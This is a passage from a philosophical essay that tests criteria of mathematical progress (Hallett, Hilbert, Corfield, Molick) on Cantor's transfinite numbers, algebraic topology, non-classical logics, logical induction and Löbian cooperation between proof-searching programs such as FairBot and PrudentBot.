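Hallett revised Hilbert's test in a two-part article of 1979. He had noticed that a theory might supply only part of a solution, or might solve a problem that nobody had posed until after the theory appeared. As Molick states the revised criterion, a new theory T₂ is progress over its predecessor T₁ if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Mathematicians use T₂ in at least one problem P that T₁ did not solve. This excludes a theory that only restates known results in new language. A more elegant proof of an old theorem doesn't count either.
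- P is not of T₂'s own making. This excludes puzzles that exist only because of the theory's definitions, such as questions about heptiles. Lakatos made a similar complaint about Carnap's urns.
- Nobody used the statement that solves P to construct T₂. This excludes assuming the answer. Otherwise anyone could "solve" the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by adding the answer as an axiom.

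Unlike Hilbert, Hallett allows researchers to design T₂ to solve P, provided that they don't build in the solution. Finding Bernoulli's curve can therefore count in favour of the calculus of variations.

### Cantor's transfinite numbers

Cantor came to transfinite numbers through trigonometric series, which are infinite sums of the form

a₀/2 + (a₁ cos x + b₁ sin x) + (a₂ cos 2x + b₂ sin 2x) + …

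Cantor proved in 1870 that if a series of this kind adds up to 0 at every x, all its coefficients must be 0. It follows that two different series cannot have the same sum at every x, because their difference would add up to 0 everywhere. He then asked whether the coefficients must still be 0 if the series does not add up to 0 at some exceptional points.

Cantor's argument deals with any exceptional point that is isolated, meaning that no others are arbitrarily close to it. Such a point makes no difference, so it can be removed. Removing all the isolated points may isolate others, and the argument then applies to them. Suppose the exceptional points are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, together with 0. Every point except 0 is isolated, so the first round removes all the others and the second removes 0. In 1872 Cantor proved the theorem for every set of exceptional points for which this process leaves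 no points after finitely many rounds.

Some sets need more than any finite number of rounds. One example has a set that needs one round between ½ and 1, a set that needs two between ⅓ and ½, a set that needs three between ¼ and ⅓, and so on, together with the point 0. After any finite number of rounds, there are still other points arbitrarily close to 0. After all the finite rounds, only 0 remains, and one further round removes it. Cantor needed numbers for the stages beyond the finite ones. He called the first of them ω, so this set becomes empty at stage ω + 1. According to Dauben, in *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set Theory*, Cantor had once believed that nobody could consistently formulate the idea of an actual infinite, and changed his mind because he found these numbers indispensable for developing his mathematics.

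With transfinite stages the crossing-off argument can continue, and the theorem extends to every countable closed set of exceptional points. This seems to be progress by Hallett's criterion. The finite version did not cover all of these sets, the question about trigonometric series is older than the transfinite numbers, and Cantor did not define ω by assuming the answer. Hilbert's test gives a less certain result, because the transfinite numbers grew out of work on this problem.

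A critic might object that nobody interested in heat or vibrating strings would have asked about a set that takes ω + 1 rounds to empty. The problem looks like one the programme created for itself if it is described as "Are these peculiar sets harmless?", but not if it is described as "Which exceptional points are harmless?" The broader description seems fairer, since Cantor was working on that question before he published anything on transfinite numbers, but the criterion doesn't specify how broadly to describe a problem.

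Some of Cantor's best-known work earns no credit for its choice of problem, because the problem had already been solved. In 1874 he proved that the real numbers can't be arranged in a list, whereas the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients can. It follows that some real numbers do not solve any such equation, but Joseph Liouville had already found examples in 1844. Cantor's proof also shows that these numbers are the overwhelming majority of the real numbers.

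The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It was the first of the problems Hilbert presented in 1900 (Rowe, 2023, *On the Origins of Cantor's Paradox*). The problem arose within set theory, and the usual axioms of set theory can't settle it.

Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses induction up to the transfinite number ε₀, is harder to classify. Hallett wanted to allow for problems that arise after the theory, and the consistency of arithmetic looks like one. But von Neumann's history of the period suggests that set theory helped to create this problem. Contradictions in set theory led to a dispute about rigour, and Hilbert responded by looking for consistency proofs.

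Still, the consistency of Peano arithmetic is a question about ordinary whole numbers, and someone who rejects transfinite numbers can understand it and want an answer. This suggests a workable reading of Hallett's condition, on which a problem is not of a theory's own making if people can state it, and have reason to care about it, without using the theory's concepts.

### Algebraic topology as a research programme

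Lakatos himself suggested algebraic topology as an example of a mathematical research programme, according to Corfield's *Thomas Kuhn, Modern Mathematics and the Dynamics of Reason* (2022). Corfield examined the suggestion in *Beyond the methodology of mathematical research programmes* (2003) and looked back on the results in the 2022 paper.

The subject continues the study of Euler's formula. Topologists attach numbers or algebraic structures to spaces to tell them apart. Euler's count, adjusted for ring-shaped faces, is 2 for the surface of a cube and 0 for the surface of a picture frame, so neither surface can be stretched into the other. The count is also 0 for the Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side, so topologists distinguish it from the frame using *homology*, which records which loops enclose a piece of surface. The Klein bottle has a loop that encloses a piece of surface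 when travelled twice but not when travelled once, and the frame has no such loop.

Lakatos expected the hard core of the algebraic topology programme to be a set of axioms that emerged from earlier informal work. Corfield found that mathematicians kept overturning their axioms between Henri Poincaré's founding papers and the 1952 axioms of Samuel Eilenberg and Norman Steenrod. Their aim of using algebra to answer questions about spaces stayed the same.

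Corfield also found little sign of rivalry. The likeliest competitor, point-set topology, mostly addressed different questions. Michael Atiyah reportedly steered Oxford students away from it because he expected algebraic topology to give deeper results, not because the two theories conflicted. Corfield suggests there is more "room" for good work in mathematics than in science. If mathematical programmes rarely compete, a degenerating programme may never have a better rival to replace it.

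Algebraic topology should pass Hallett's test easily, because mathematicians now use its tools in fields from number theory to the study of long-run averages. Corfield doesn't think that its importance lies mainly in solving notable problems, though. He values the general prospect that it opened up, and his standard of progress is correspondingly broad. Paseau lists five signs:

- new calculations in an existing field, which may settle old conjectures
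- connections between existing fields
- a helpful reorganisation of existing fields
- the prospect of new fields with a conceptual motivation
- successful applications outside mathematics

Corfield applied these criteria to *groupoids*. A groupoid is like a network of reversible journeys between cities, where two journeys can be combined if the second starts where the first ends. The more familiar group is the special case with only one city, so every journey ends where it started. Groupoids do well on reorganisation and new fields, and relatively poorly on calculations and outside applications.

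Five signs give a fuller picture than a single test, but someone has to weigh them to reach a verdict, and supporters of a theory will tend to stress the signs on which it does well. Reorganisation is probably the easiest to claim. Corfield objected to Koetsier's count of theorems partly because it ignores reorganisation and new techniques. Paseau replies that a technique is ultimately *for* something, and that reorganising a field may be valuable only if it leads to more general theorems or to theorems that connect different areas. That seems right to demand of mature work, but it could be unfair to a reorganisation that is only a few years old.

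### Progress in logic

Logicians face a similar problem when they compare theories of correct reasoning. In 1989 Graham Priest used Lakatos's terms to argue that classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, was degenerating. According to Molick, Priest held that it no longer led to novel facts or important formal results. Timothy Williamson replied in 2018 that classical logic has an excellent record in mathematics, and that even the proponents of most rival logics rely on it to prove theorems about their own systems. Priest defends a rival logic, and Molick thinks this may have biased his account.

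Andrew Aberdein and Stephen Read found in 2009 that the same evidence often supports both sides of disputes between rival logics. The liar paradox ("this sentence is false") may lead one logician to make a cautious repair within classical logic and another to build a new logic, so an anomaly for one programme can count as a success for its rival.

Molick concludes that applying Hallett's criterion to non-classical logics would "cut too deep", partly because logicians usually design a logic's rules with the problem in mind. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If it is raining, then it is raining or pigs can fly, and if it is also not raining, then pigs can fly. *Paraconsistent* logics can handle contradictory theories because their designers chose rules that block this result, a choice that a defender of classical logic can call ad hoc.

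The other reason is that most non-classical logics are weaker than classical logic. Classical logic proves everything they prove, so Molick infers that they can't produce novel facts. Only logics in which some classically invalid arguments are valid would be good candidates for progress.

This inference is too quick, as Molick's own example of intuitionistic logic shows. Intuitionists reject the general law that every statement is either true or false. Classical mathematicians can use that law to prove that some irrational number raised to an irrational power is rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. The proof doesn't establish which case holds. An intuitionistic proof must supply a specific example, such as √2 raised to the power log₂ 9, which is 3.

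A weaker logic can therefore give more information about a theorem that classical logic also proves. Molick mentions the Curry–Howard correspondence, which links intuitionistic proofs with computer programs and made the logic useful in computer science. L. E. J. Brouwer could hardly have designed intuitionism for this use when he began it in 1907, so intuitionistic logic has a good claim to pass Hallett's test as it stands.

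Under Molick's replacement, a new logic is progress if people use it on a problem that its predecessor did not solve and if it introduces a new intuition about what logical words such as "not" mean. On this view, successful programmes alternate between new intuitions and technical work. For example, Arend Heyting and others worked out a precise interpretation of Brouwer's earlier ideas about mental construction. Modal logic, the study of necessity and possibility, developed much further after Saul Kripke introduced a new way to interpret it.

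The demand for intuition is a sensible addition, because a programme could produce technical results indefinitely without clarifying anything. But the new criterion leaves out both of Hallett's safeguards, against problems a programme creates for itself and against building in the solution. Molick leaves it to logicians to debate whether a new intuition is ad hoc. Because most non-classical theories satisfy the criterion, as Molick observes, it is not much use for telling progressive programmes from degenerating ones.

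### Partial solutions and late verdicts

Hallett's worry about partial solutions is serious, as the history of the Poincaré conjecture illustrates. The conjecture is that a finite three-dimensional space without edges is a stretched sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton devised a way to even out a space's curvature over time, as heat evens out, and in 1982 he used it to settle the question for spaces with a certain kind of positive curvature. Grigori Perelman completed the proof about twenty years later. *Mounting or Solving Open Problems* (2012) credits Hamilton with laying out the route and notes that Perelman declined major prizes partly because Hamilton had not received equal recognition.

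Hamilton's work had failed as of 1995 if the test was whether it had proved the full conjecture. Hallett's wording is more generous, since it requires only that mathematicians use the theory in working on the problem, but a strict judge would still have had to wait for Perelman. It seems fair here to count the positively curved case as a smaller problem that Hamilton solved completely. However, researchers can nearly always find a problem small enough for their methods, just as Beta could always retreat to a safer class of polyhedra, so the smaller problem should at least be one that other people wanted solved.

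The criterion is also lenient in that a single outside problem is enough to meet it, however minor. Molick describes Hallett as offering a minimal requirement, which fits this leniency better than "if and only if" does. A programme that has met the requirement once in thirty years has shown very little, but the criterion does not measure how much progress a theory has made.

### Whether any general standard fits mathematics

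Brendan Larvor doubts that philosophers should look for a universal standard. In *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, he argues that a standard which applies equally to Newton, Marx and Freud must ignore subject matter and is at best a blunt instrument for understanding mathematics. Much of the value of a proof lies in methods that belong to mathematics alone. Cantor's diagonal argument, for instance, builds a number that differs from the first number on a list in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on. Alfred Tarski and Kurt Gödel later used modified forms of it in some of their most famous results, so someone who counted only solved problems would notice the argument's value late, if at all.

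Larvor also describes a study in which Mary Leng attended George Elliott's 1998 seminar on C*-algebras in Toronto. Elliott added unproved lemmas to his theorem as temporary conditions, to see later which ones he needed. This resembles lemma-incorporation, except that no counterexample prompted it. Larvor concludes that philosophers have to stretch general patterns so far to fit such cases that there is little reason to prefer one to another. He would rather study the reasons mathematicians give for calling some work deep and other work trivial.

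These are good objections to a general theory of how mathematicians work, but they have less force against Hallett's criterion, which concerns only what a theory has helped to solve. That criterion is crude, but it may be adequate for finding out whether a programme has ever helped anyone outside it. Larvor's approach also works best where there is a large community with settled judgements. In a field as small as agent foundations, the people best able to recognise depth are mostly those who did the work.

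### The criteria as tests

Anyone applying these criteria should first state the theory's predecessor, the problem and the date of the judgment, since changing any of them can change the result.

| Criterion | Test | Sign of failure | Transfinite numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Does the field, or a close neighbour, still take ideas from experience? | Many small branches that matter only to specialists | At risk, but close to analysis |
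| Hilbert | Has the theory solved an old problem that nobody designed it for? | Every success was a design goal | Doubtful for trigonometric series |
| Hallett | Has it helped with an outside problem that its predecessor left unsolved, without the answer being built in? | Restatements, home-made puzzles or assumed answers | Pass |
| Koetsier | How many significant theorems and conjectures has it produced? | Few, or many that only insiders value | Many |
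| Corfield's five signs | Which of the five does it show? | None, or only reorganisation | Most, but few applications outside mathematics |
| Molick (for logics) | Does it solve a new problem and change how people understand the basic terms? | Technique without new ideas, or ideas without results | Pass, if extended to mathematics |

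## Unanticipated consequences as the mathematical form of novel prediction

Under Hallett's criterion, a theory gets no credit for a solution that someone used to construct it, and philosophers of science have long argued about a similar rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". The debate has since produced several definitions of novelty. One of them, use-novelty, depends on how people construct a theory, so it can apply to definitions and theorems as well as to predictions about planets.

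### Mercury and three kinds of novelty

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slightly on each trip round. Astronomers had known since 1859 that it shifts a little more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, about 43 arcseconds a century. The three main accounts of novelty that Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, describes disagree about this case:

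- *Temporal novelty*: nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared. Lakatos took this view in 1970. Mercury's orbit fails the test.
- *Novelty relative to rivals*: no other theory explains the fact. Alan Musgrave proposed this in 1974. Mercury's orbit passes, because Newtonian mechanics didn't explain the extra shift.
- *Use-novelty*: the theorist did not build the theory to fit the fact. Elie Zahar proposed a version of this in 1973. Mercury's orbit passes if Einstein did not use it to construct the theory.

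The temporal account oddly implies that general relativity would have had better support if nineteenth-century astronomers had made fewer observations. Musgrave's account avoids this, but it makes a theory's support depend on which competitors happen to exist.

Use-novelty is also hard to judge, because one has to establish what a theorist used to build the theory. Einstein had hoped for years to explain Mercury's orbit, but one can hope to explain a fact without building it into a theory. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the extra shift from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein later gave this failure as one reason for abandoning that version. So the orbit helped eliminate an earlier candidate, though it supplied no part of the final equations.

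John Worrall's version of use-novelty depends less on what the theorist had in mind than on whether the theory needed the fact. The wave theory of light, for instance, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes then give the wave theory itself no new support, because the physicist used them to calculate the wavelength. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result does support the theory.

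### An argument for mathematical novelty

Martin and Hjortland (2020) argue in *Logical Predictivism* that theories of logic, like scientific theories, prove their worth partly through successful predictions. For mathematical definitions, the natural counterpart of use-novelty is that a consequence counts as novel if nobody used it to choose the definition.

Suppose someone wants a typical value for the numbers 2, 3 and 7, and chooses the value that minimises the sum of the squared distances to them. That value is 4. The differences from it are −2, −1 and 3, which add up to zero, as they would for any list of numbers. This counts slightly in the definition's favour, because the definition wasn't chosen to produce that result. It would earn no credit if the typical value had been defined as the one whose differences add up to zero.

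An argument that such bonuses can be progress in agent foundations has four premises:

1. Whether a result is novel depends on how people constructed the theory, not on when they learned of the result.
2. In mathematics, desirable properties and unsolved problems can play the part that facts play in science.
3. Researchers did not use some of their desiderata to construct the object that satisfies them.
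4. Those desiderata mattered for reasons independent of the research programme.

If all four are true, a proof that the object satisfies those desiderata is progress in much the same sense as a confirmed novel prediction.

### Why the way a definition arose could matter

Jarrett Leplin objected to use-novelty on the grounds that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how well the evidence supports a theory. The objection looks even more damaging in mathematics, because a theorem about logical inductors is equally true whether Garrabrant wanted it from the start or came across it by accident.

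But how a definition arose can affect what else we should expect of it. Patrick Maher imagined one person who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another who watches the same tosses and then recites the results. Both then predict heads for the hundredth. We have reason to trust the first person more, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method.

Marc Lange explained the difference by saying that the reciter's list is probably an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of claims in which the truth of one gives no reason to believe the others. A definition can be an arbitrary conjunction too. If it simply lists ten required properties, knowing that an object has all ten gives us little reason to expect an eleventh, but if the ten follow from a single requirement, we have some reason to expect other good properties.

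The rule against crediting built-in success can also be too strict. In Colin Howson's example, an urn contains an unknown proportion of black tickets. After many draws, the proportion of black tickets drawn is a well-supported estimate of the proportion in the urn, even though the statistician constructed the estimate from those draws. Similarly, meeting a list of desiderata that might have conflicted can be a discovery, but it gives less reason to expect success beyond the list.

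### Theorems that the definition already contains

A more basic objection to the second premise is that every theorem about an object already follows from the object's definition, so nothing could have turned out differently. Halley's comet might have failed to return, but the consequences of Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion were settled once they had defined it.

Part of this objection also applies to science, since Newton's laws and the observed part of the comet's path already implied the date of its return. Several philosophers have pointed out that no causal explanation can account for why a theory implies what it does. But we still need to explain why the theorist chose a theory with true implications, and we can ask the same about a mathematician who chose a definition with valuable implications.

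A researcher can also be wrong about what a definition implies, and a proof can reveal the mistake. For example, a theorem shows that logical inductors do not become certain of every true universal claim after seeing enough instances, though someone might have hoped they would. A disproved expectation like this is the closest thing in mathematics to a failed empirical prediction, such as a predicted comet not appearing.

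The comparison is limited, however, because the comet's return supported a claim about how bodies move, while a theorem about calibration supports, at most, the claim that the definition captures part of what people mean by good reasoning. The theorem is not evidence that any existing machine reasons this way. Describing how likely the theorem was beforehand also requires referring to someone's uncertainty about a logical fact, the kind of uncertainty that logical induction was supposed to explain.

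### Logical induction's seventeen desiderata

Logical induction is the best test of the third premise because Garrabrant and colleagues report which properties they built in. They designed their algorithm to meet only two desiderata, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and ten others followed. They take this as evidence for the criterion, and compare it with the way many attractive features of ordinary probability follow from immunity to Dutch books alone.

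As a measure of novelty, the count of ten is too high. The researchers knew most of these properties beforehand and could have discarded definitions until they found one that had them all. In that case, the final definition's success would be partly due to selection, as general relativity's success with Mercury arguably was.

There is good evidence of selection for two properties. One is the ability to learn statistical patterns, for which Garrabrant devised a test in 2014. In the powers of 2 and many other fast-growing sequences, the first digit is 1 about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2). Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would assign this probability to a first digit of 1 when the numbers were too large to calculate. The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* observes that passing this "Benford test" is extremely easy if the answer is written into the algorithm, but that passing in a natural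 way is harder. In another post from the same series, Garrabrant (2015) describes an approach based on Solomonoff induction that failed the test.

The other property is coherence in the limit, which Demski's procedure of 2012 already had. Garrabrant spent much of 2015 trying to combine it with success on the Benford test. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) took a step in this direction by strengthening coherence in the limit. In February 2016 Garrabrant noticed that both goals were special cases of a single goal, a market in which no gambler with limited starting wealth can make unlimited gains. The two properties therefore guided the search for the criterion, even though they also follow from it.

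*Inductive Coherence* also shows that a definition may yield some further results but not others. Its definition requires the probabilities in each triple to come to add up to about 1, and this condition extends to larger groups. Suppose exactly one of four sentences A, B, C and D is true. Adding the totals for the triples (A, B, "C or D") and (C, D, "neither C nor D"), then subtracting the total for ("C or D", "neither C nor D", a contradiction), gives about 1. The extra terms cancel or vanish, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D add up to about 1. This result does follow from the definition, but it is close to what the definition already required. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask whether their definition ensures that a reasoner will quickly spot every quickly identifiable pattern, and they answer "probably not".

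A stricter count therefore separates properties that guided the search from properties with no known role in it.

| Desideratum | Reported role | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Computability; resistance to efficient Dutch books | Built in | Built in |
| Coherence in the limit; learning statistical patterns | Derived | Guided the search |
| Approximate coherence before the limit | Derived | Guided the search through *Inductive Coherence* |
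| Calibration: claims given 30% come true about 30% of the time | Derived | Closely related to statistical patterns |
| No certainty without proof; some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list; eventually predicting as well as Solomonoff's ideal | Derived | No known role in the search |
| Conditional probabilities that behave approximately as Bayes's theorem requires | Derived | No known role in the search |
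| Knowing one's own beliefs; trusting one's later beliefs | Derived | No known role in the search |
| Gaifman inductivity; efficiency; decision rationality | Not met | Not met |
| Sensible answers about impossible situations; crediting a new theory for explaining old evidence | Unclear | Unclear |

This leaves six properties in three clusters, which we could call open-mindedness, conditioning and self-knowledge. The record may well be incomplete, because Garrabrant and Demski sometimes rejected candidates for faults that are not on any list. They had abandoned an early proposal because learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability it assigned to B. MIRI had also wanted a theory of self-trust since 2013.

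But the first algorithm that passed the Benford test and had a coherent limit already had nearly all the properties in the final paper, so the researchers did not have to keep adjusting it until it had these six. They spent most of the next six months cleaning up the theory. This account comes from the researchers themselves. If it is right, it strongly supports the third premise, because the properties in the three clusters followed from a definition found for other reasons.

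### Who wrote the list

Someone could also choose the desiderata to fit theorems they had already proved. The paper reviews properties "for historical context", and it was published after its theorems were proved. Deborah Mayo discusses a study with a similar problem. It compared many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, so some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A mathematician who proves a hundred theorems and then announces that the most attractive ones had always been desirable would deserve the same suspicion.

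This is less worrying because several of the listed properties were proposed long before the paper. I. J. Good asked for approximate coherence in 1950, Rudolf Carnap warned against certainty without proof in 1962, and Leonard Savage called for learning from statistical patterns in 1967. Calibration goes back to Pascal. The list also includes five properties that the paper doesn't claim to achieve, which someone stacking the list would have had little reason to include.

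The fourth premise is weaker for some items. Garrabrant and colleagues know of no formal statement before Demski's in 2012 that every consistent theory should get some probability, so there is little outside demand for that requirement in that form to support the programme. They also doubt whether a good reasoner should always know that it knows something, since it is unclear where the regress would stop, and deriving that property adds little if nobody is sure it is desirable.

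Most of the guarantees hold only eventually, which limits the value of the other results. Savage might not have been satisfied with a reasoner that learns the right frequencies after an unknown number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues also accept that people can reasonably disagree about how well the algorithm meets some of the desiderata.

### How surprising the success was

Suppose, for illustration, that a plausible definition has an even chance of having each of ten properties, independently of the others. The probability that it has all ten is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so it would be remarkable if it did.

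The properties are probably not independent, though. If they come in three clusters, and each cluster stands or falls together with a chance of one half, the probability is (½)³, or 1 in 8. If researchers then tried eight such definitions and kept any that worked, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (⅞)⁸ ≈ 0.66.

A success that had about a two in three chance of happening is not surprising. With ten independent properties, the same eight attempts would still have had less than a 1% chance of producing a success.

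Using 0.66 gives logical induction too little credit. Repeated attempts increase the chance of success only if researchers would have kept trying until they got the properties in question. They seem to have done this for the Benford test and for coherence in the limit, but the first definition to combine those two also had the remaining clusters of properties. So 1 in 8 is a better figure, given these invented odds.

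Dependence between the properties is only partly a reason to discount them. Writers from Good to Demski had proposed them separately, for different reasons, so it is informative to learn that one criterion implies them all, just as it was to learn that one law governs both falling apples and the Moon. Logical induction therefore made progress of the kind the argument describes, though with roughly three novel successes rather than ten.

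### Outside problems and home-made ones

Use-novelty concerns properties that follow from a definition, while Hallett's criterion concerns whether a theory helped with an outside problem that its predecessor had left unsolved. Some work in agent foundations does better on one test than on the other.

Reflective oracles pass Hallett's test fairly easily. Economists posed the grain of truth problem in the 1990s, and one can understand it without knowing what an oracle is. Earlier solutions covered only small classes of strategies. The oracle's definition also doesn't assume the answer. It concerns the output probabilities of programs, and it takes further work to show that the class of strategies built with the oracle contains its own best responses.

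It is less clear when reflective oracles met the criterion. Leike and colleagues announced a solution in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues supplied the correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem only in 2025. Someone who applied the criterion in 2020 would have had to rely on the 2016 result about Thompson sampling, which concerns a different way of learning from Kalai and Lehrer's. Reflective oracles do less well on Hilbert's stricter test, because their inventors wanted from the start to describe agents that reason about one another in games.

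It is harder to show that the workarounds for the Löbian obstacle meet this standard. Few people outside the programme had asked how an agent could approve an endless line of successors that use equally strong theories, and the question makes little sense without the programme's idealised agents. The broader question of whether a reasoner can trust its own methods is much older, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace the wish for self-trust back to Hilbert in 1902. However, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to be sure that their axioms would never lead to a contradiction, and none of the workarounds provides that assurance.

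Several workarounds also come close to assuming what they are meant to prove. When each theory in a descending sequence has an axiom that the next theory is sound, a parent can approve its successor because the axioms already contain that approval. Fallenstein's repair is better because its axioms concern only consistency, and the result about agents with discounted rewards takes a separate argument. But the problem it solves is still mostly one that the programme set for itself.

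Logical induction's self-trust theorem is an exception. It follows from a criterion about betting and partly answers a question that MIRI had been asking since 2013, so it counts as a use-novel success. It is a weaker success under Hallett's criterion, because the question in its original form came from the same programme.

### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

The clearest example of a result that passes this test also uses Löb's theorem, this time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts mutual defection when they play once.

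Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. They will reason alike and reach the same choice, so their only real options are to both cooperate or both defect. Most decision theorists were not persuaded that similarity alone could justify cooperation. In the 1980s, some of them tried a stronger assumption, that the players are programs that can read each other's code.

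R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that if two players each submit CliqueBot, neither gains by submitting anything else. CliqueBot would defect against any other program, which would then earn at most 1 point instead of 2. He called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

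CliqueBot is brittle because a single-character difference makes two otherwise identical programs defect. Simulating the opponent avoids this but can go on forever, since each program would have to simulate the other simulating it. Ken Binmore had also complained in 1987 that a rational player should be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. So finding programs that cooperate safely without being identical was already an outside problem.

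*FairBot* solves it by searching for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that Löb's theorem determines which occurs. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

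1. If Peano arithmetic proves P, then FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true.
2. Peano arithmetic can establish this from FairBot's program, so it proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
4. Both copies find a proof, and both cooperate.

The same theorem prevented the parent agent from approving its successor. In the two-button case, the parent could not establish the missing implication because a proof that the right button opens the gate would not make the gate open, whereas a proof that FairBot cooperates does make FairBot cooperate, since it is programmed to act on such proofs. In his full procedure, Lakatos recommends studying old counterexamples as examples of something new, and FairBot shows how this can be fruitful.

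The two programs do not have to match. Let A mean that one version of FairBot cooperates with another, and B that the other cooperates in return. Their programs ensure that □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both true, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of both. Barasz and colleagues note that this works even if the programs use different languages or formal theories. An agent whose theory includes the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent can cooperate with one whose theory includes the true axiom that it is consistent. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) stress this advantage in a workshop version of the paper, since earlier constructions required identical or nearly identical agents.

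### A more careful bot and a shorter search

FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. But it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and doubt that anyone would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it to friends.

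They therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs. The first, in Peano arithmetic, must show that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second must show that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

For the proof about DefectBot, PrudentBot can use a slightly stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's theorem.

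Programs of this general type must check how the opponent treats a third program. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, so such a program can't tell the two apart by looking only at how they treat it.

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and perhaps none is. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. A "TrollBot" could cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues also found a family of increasingly slow cooperators. They showed that any program of the type they studied that defects against DefectBot achieves mutual cooperation with at most finitely many members of this family. They left open whether some weaker notion of the best program makes sense.

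Real programs can't search all possible proofs, but Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources and showed that they can still cooperate through the Löbian argument. If FairBot gives up after checking every proof of up to a million symbols, another FairBot could hardly describe that whole search within a million symbols. The argument still works because it uses only what the program would do if it found a proof, which takes far less space to describe. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of Critch's paper in 2019, and later work on program equilibrium, such as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), cites it.

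Researchers have since found a simpler route for groups. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor and reports proofs about a third as long or complex. In the form that Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gives, x means that everyone in the group cooperates. If a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x means.
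2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs neither a self-referential sentence like λ nor condition D3, but the agents have to follow a different rule from FairBot's. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group would cooperate given a proof that the group will cooperate.

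### The verdict on Löbian cooperation

Löbian cooperation meets every part of Hallett's criterion. Economists had posed the problem before MIRI existed, and CliqueBot had not solved the robust version. CliqueBot comes close to building in the answer, since its program specifies the one opponent it will cooperate with. FairBot's program contains no list of partners, and researchers needed a theorem to find out what it would do against itself. Löb's theorem passes even Hilbert's test, because Löb was answering a question about self-referential sentences in 1955, unrelated to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

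That last success owes more to Löb than to agent foundations, though Slepnev deserves the credit for seeing that Löb's theorem applied. The programme added PrudentBot, as well as a general theory of such programs and Critch's version of the theorem for limited resources. These contributions are substantial but smaller than the whole result.

Researchers elsewhere now use the idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on agents that learn in groups, includes the FairBot argument in an appendix. According to *Math for AI safety*, Duclaux and co-authors have formalised this kind of cooperation in the proof checker Lean and built a pipeline that writes cooperation proofs automatically. The same survey describes a competing approach, in which programs simulate each other but sometimes act without simulating, which ends the regress. The idea still passes Lakatos's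 test, but the competing approach means that Löb's theorem isn't the only way to get robust cooperation.

The result is also easy to overstate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, so rational players might submit programs that always defect. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their theorems assume that agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and can run computations that may be impossibly long, and few pairs of real agents meet these conditions.

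## Fruitful and natural definitions

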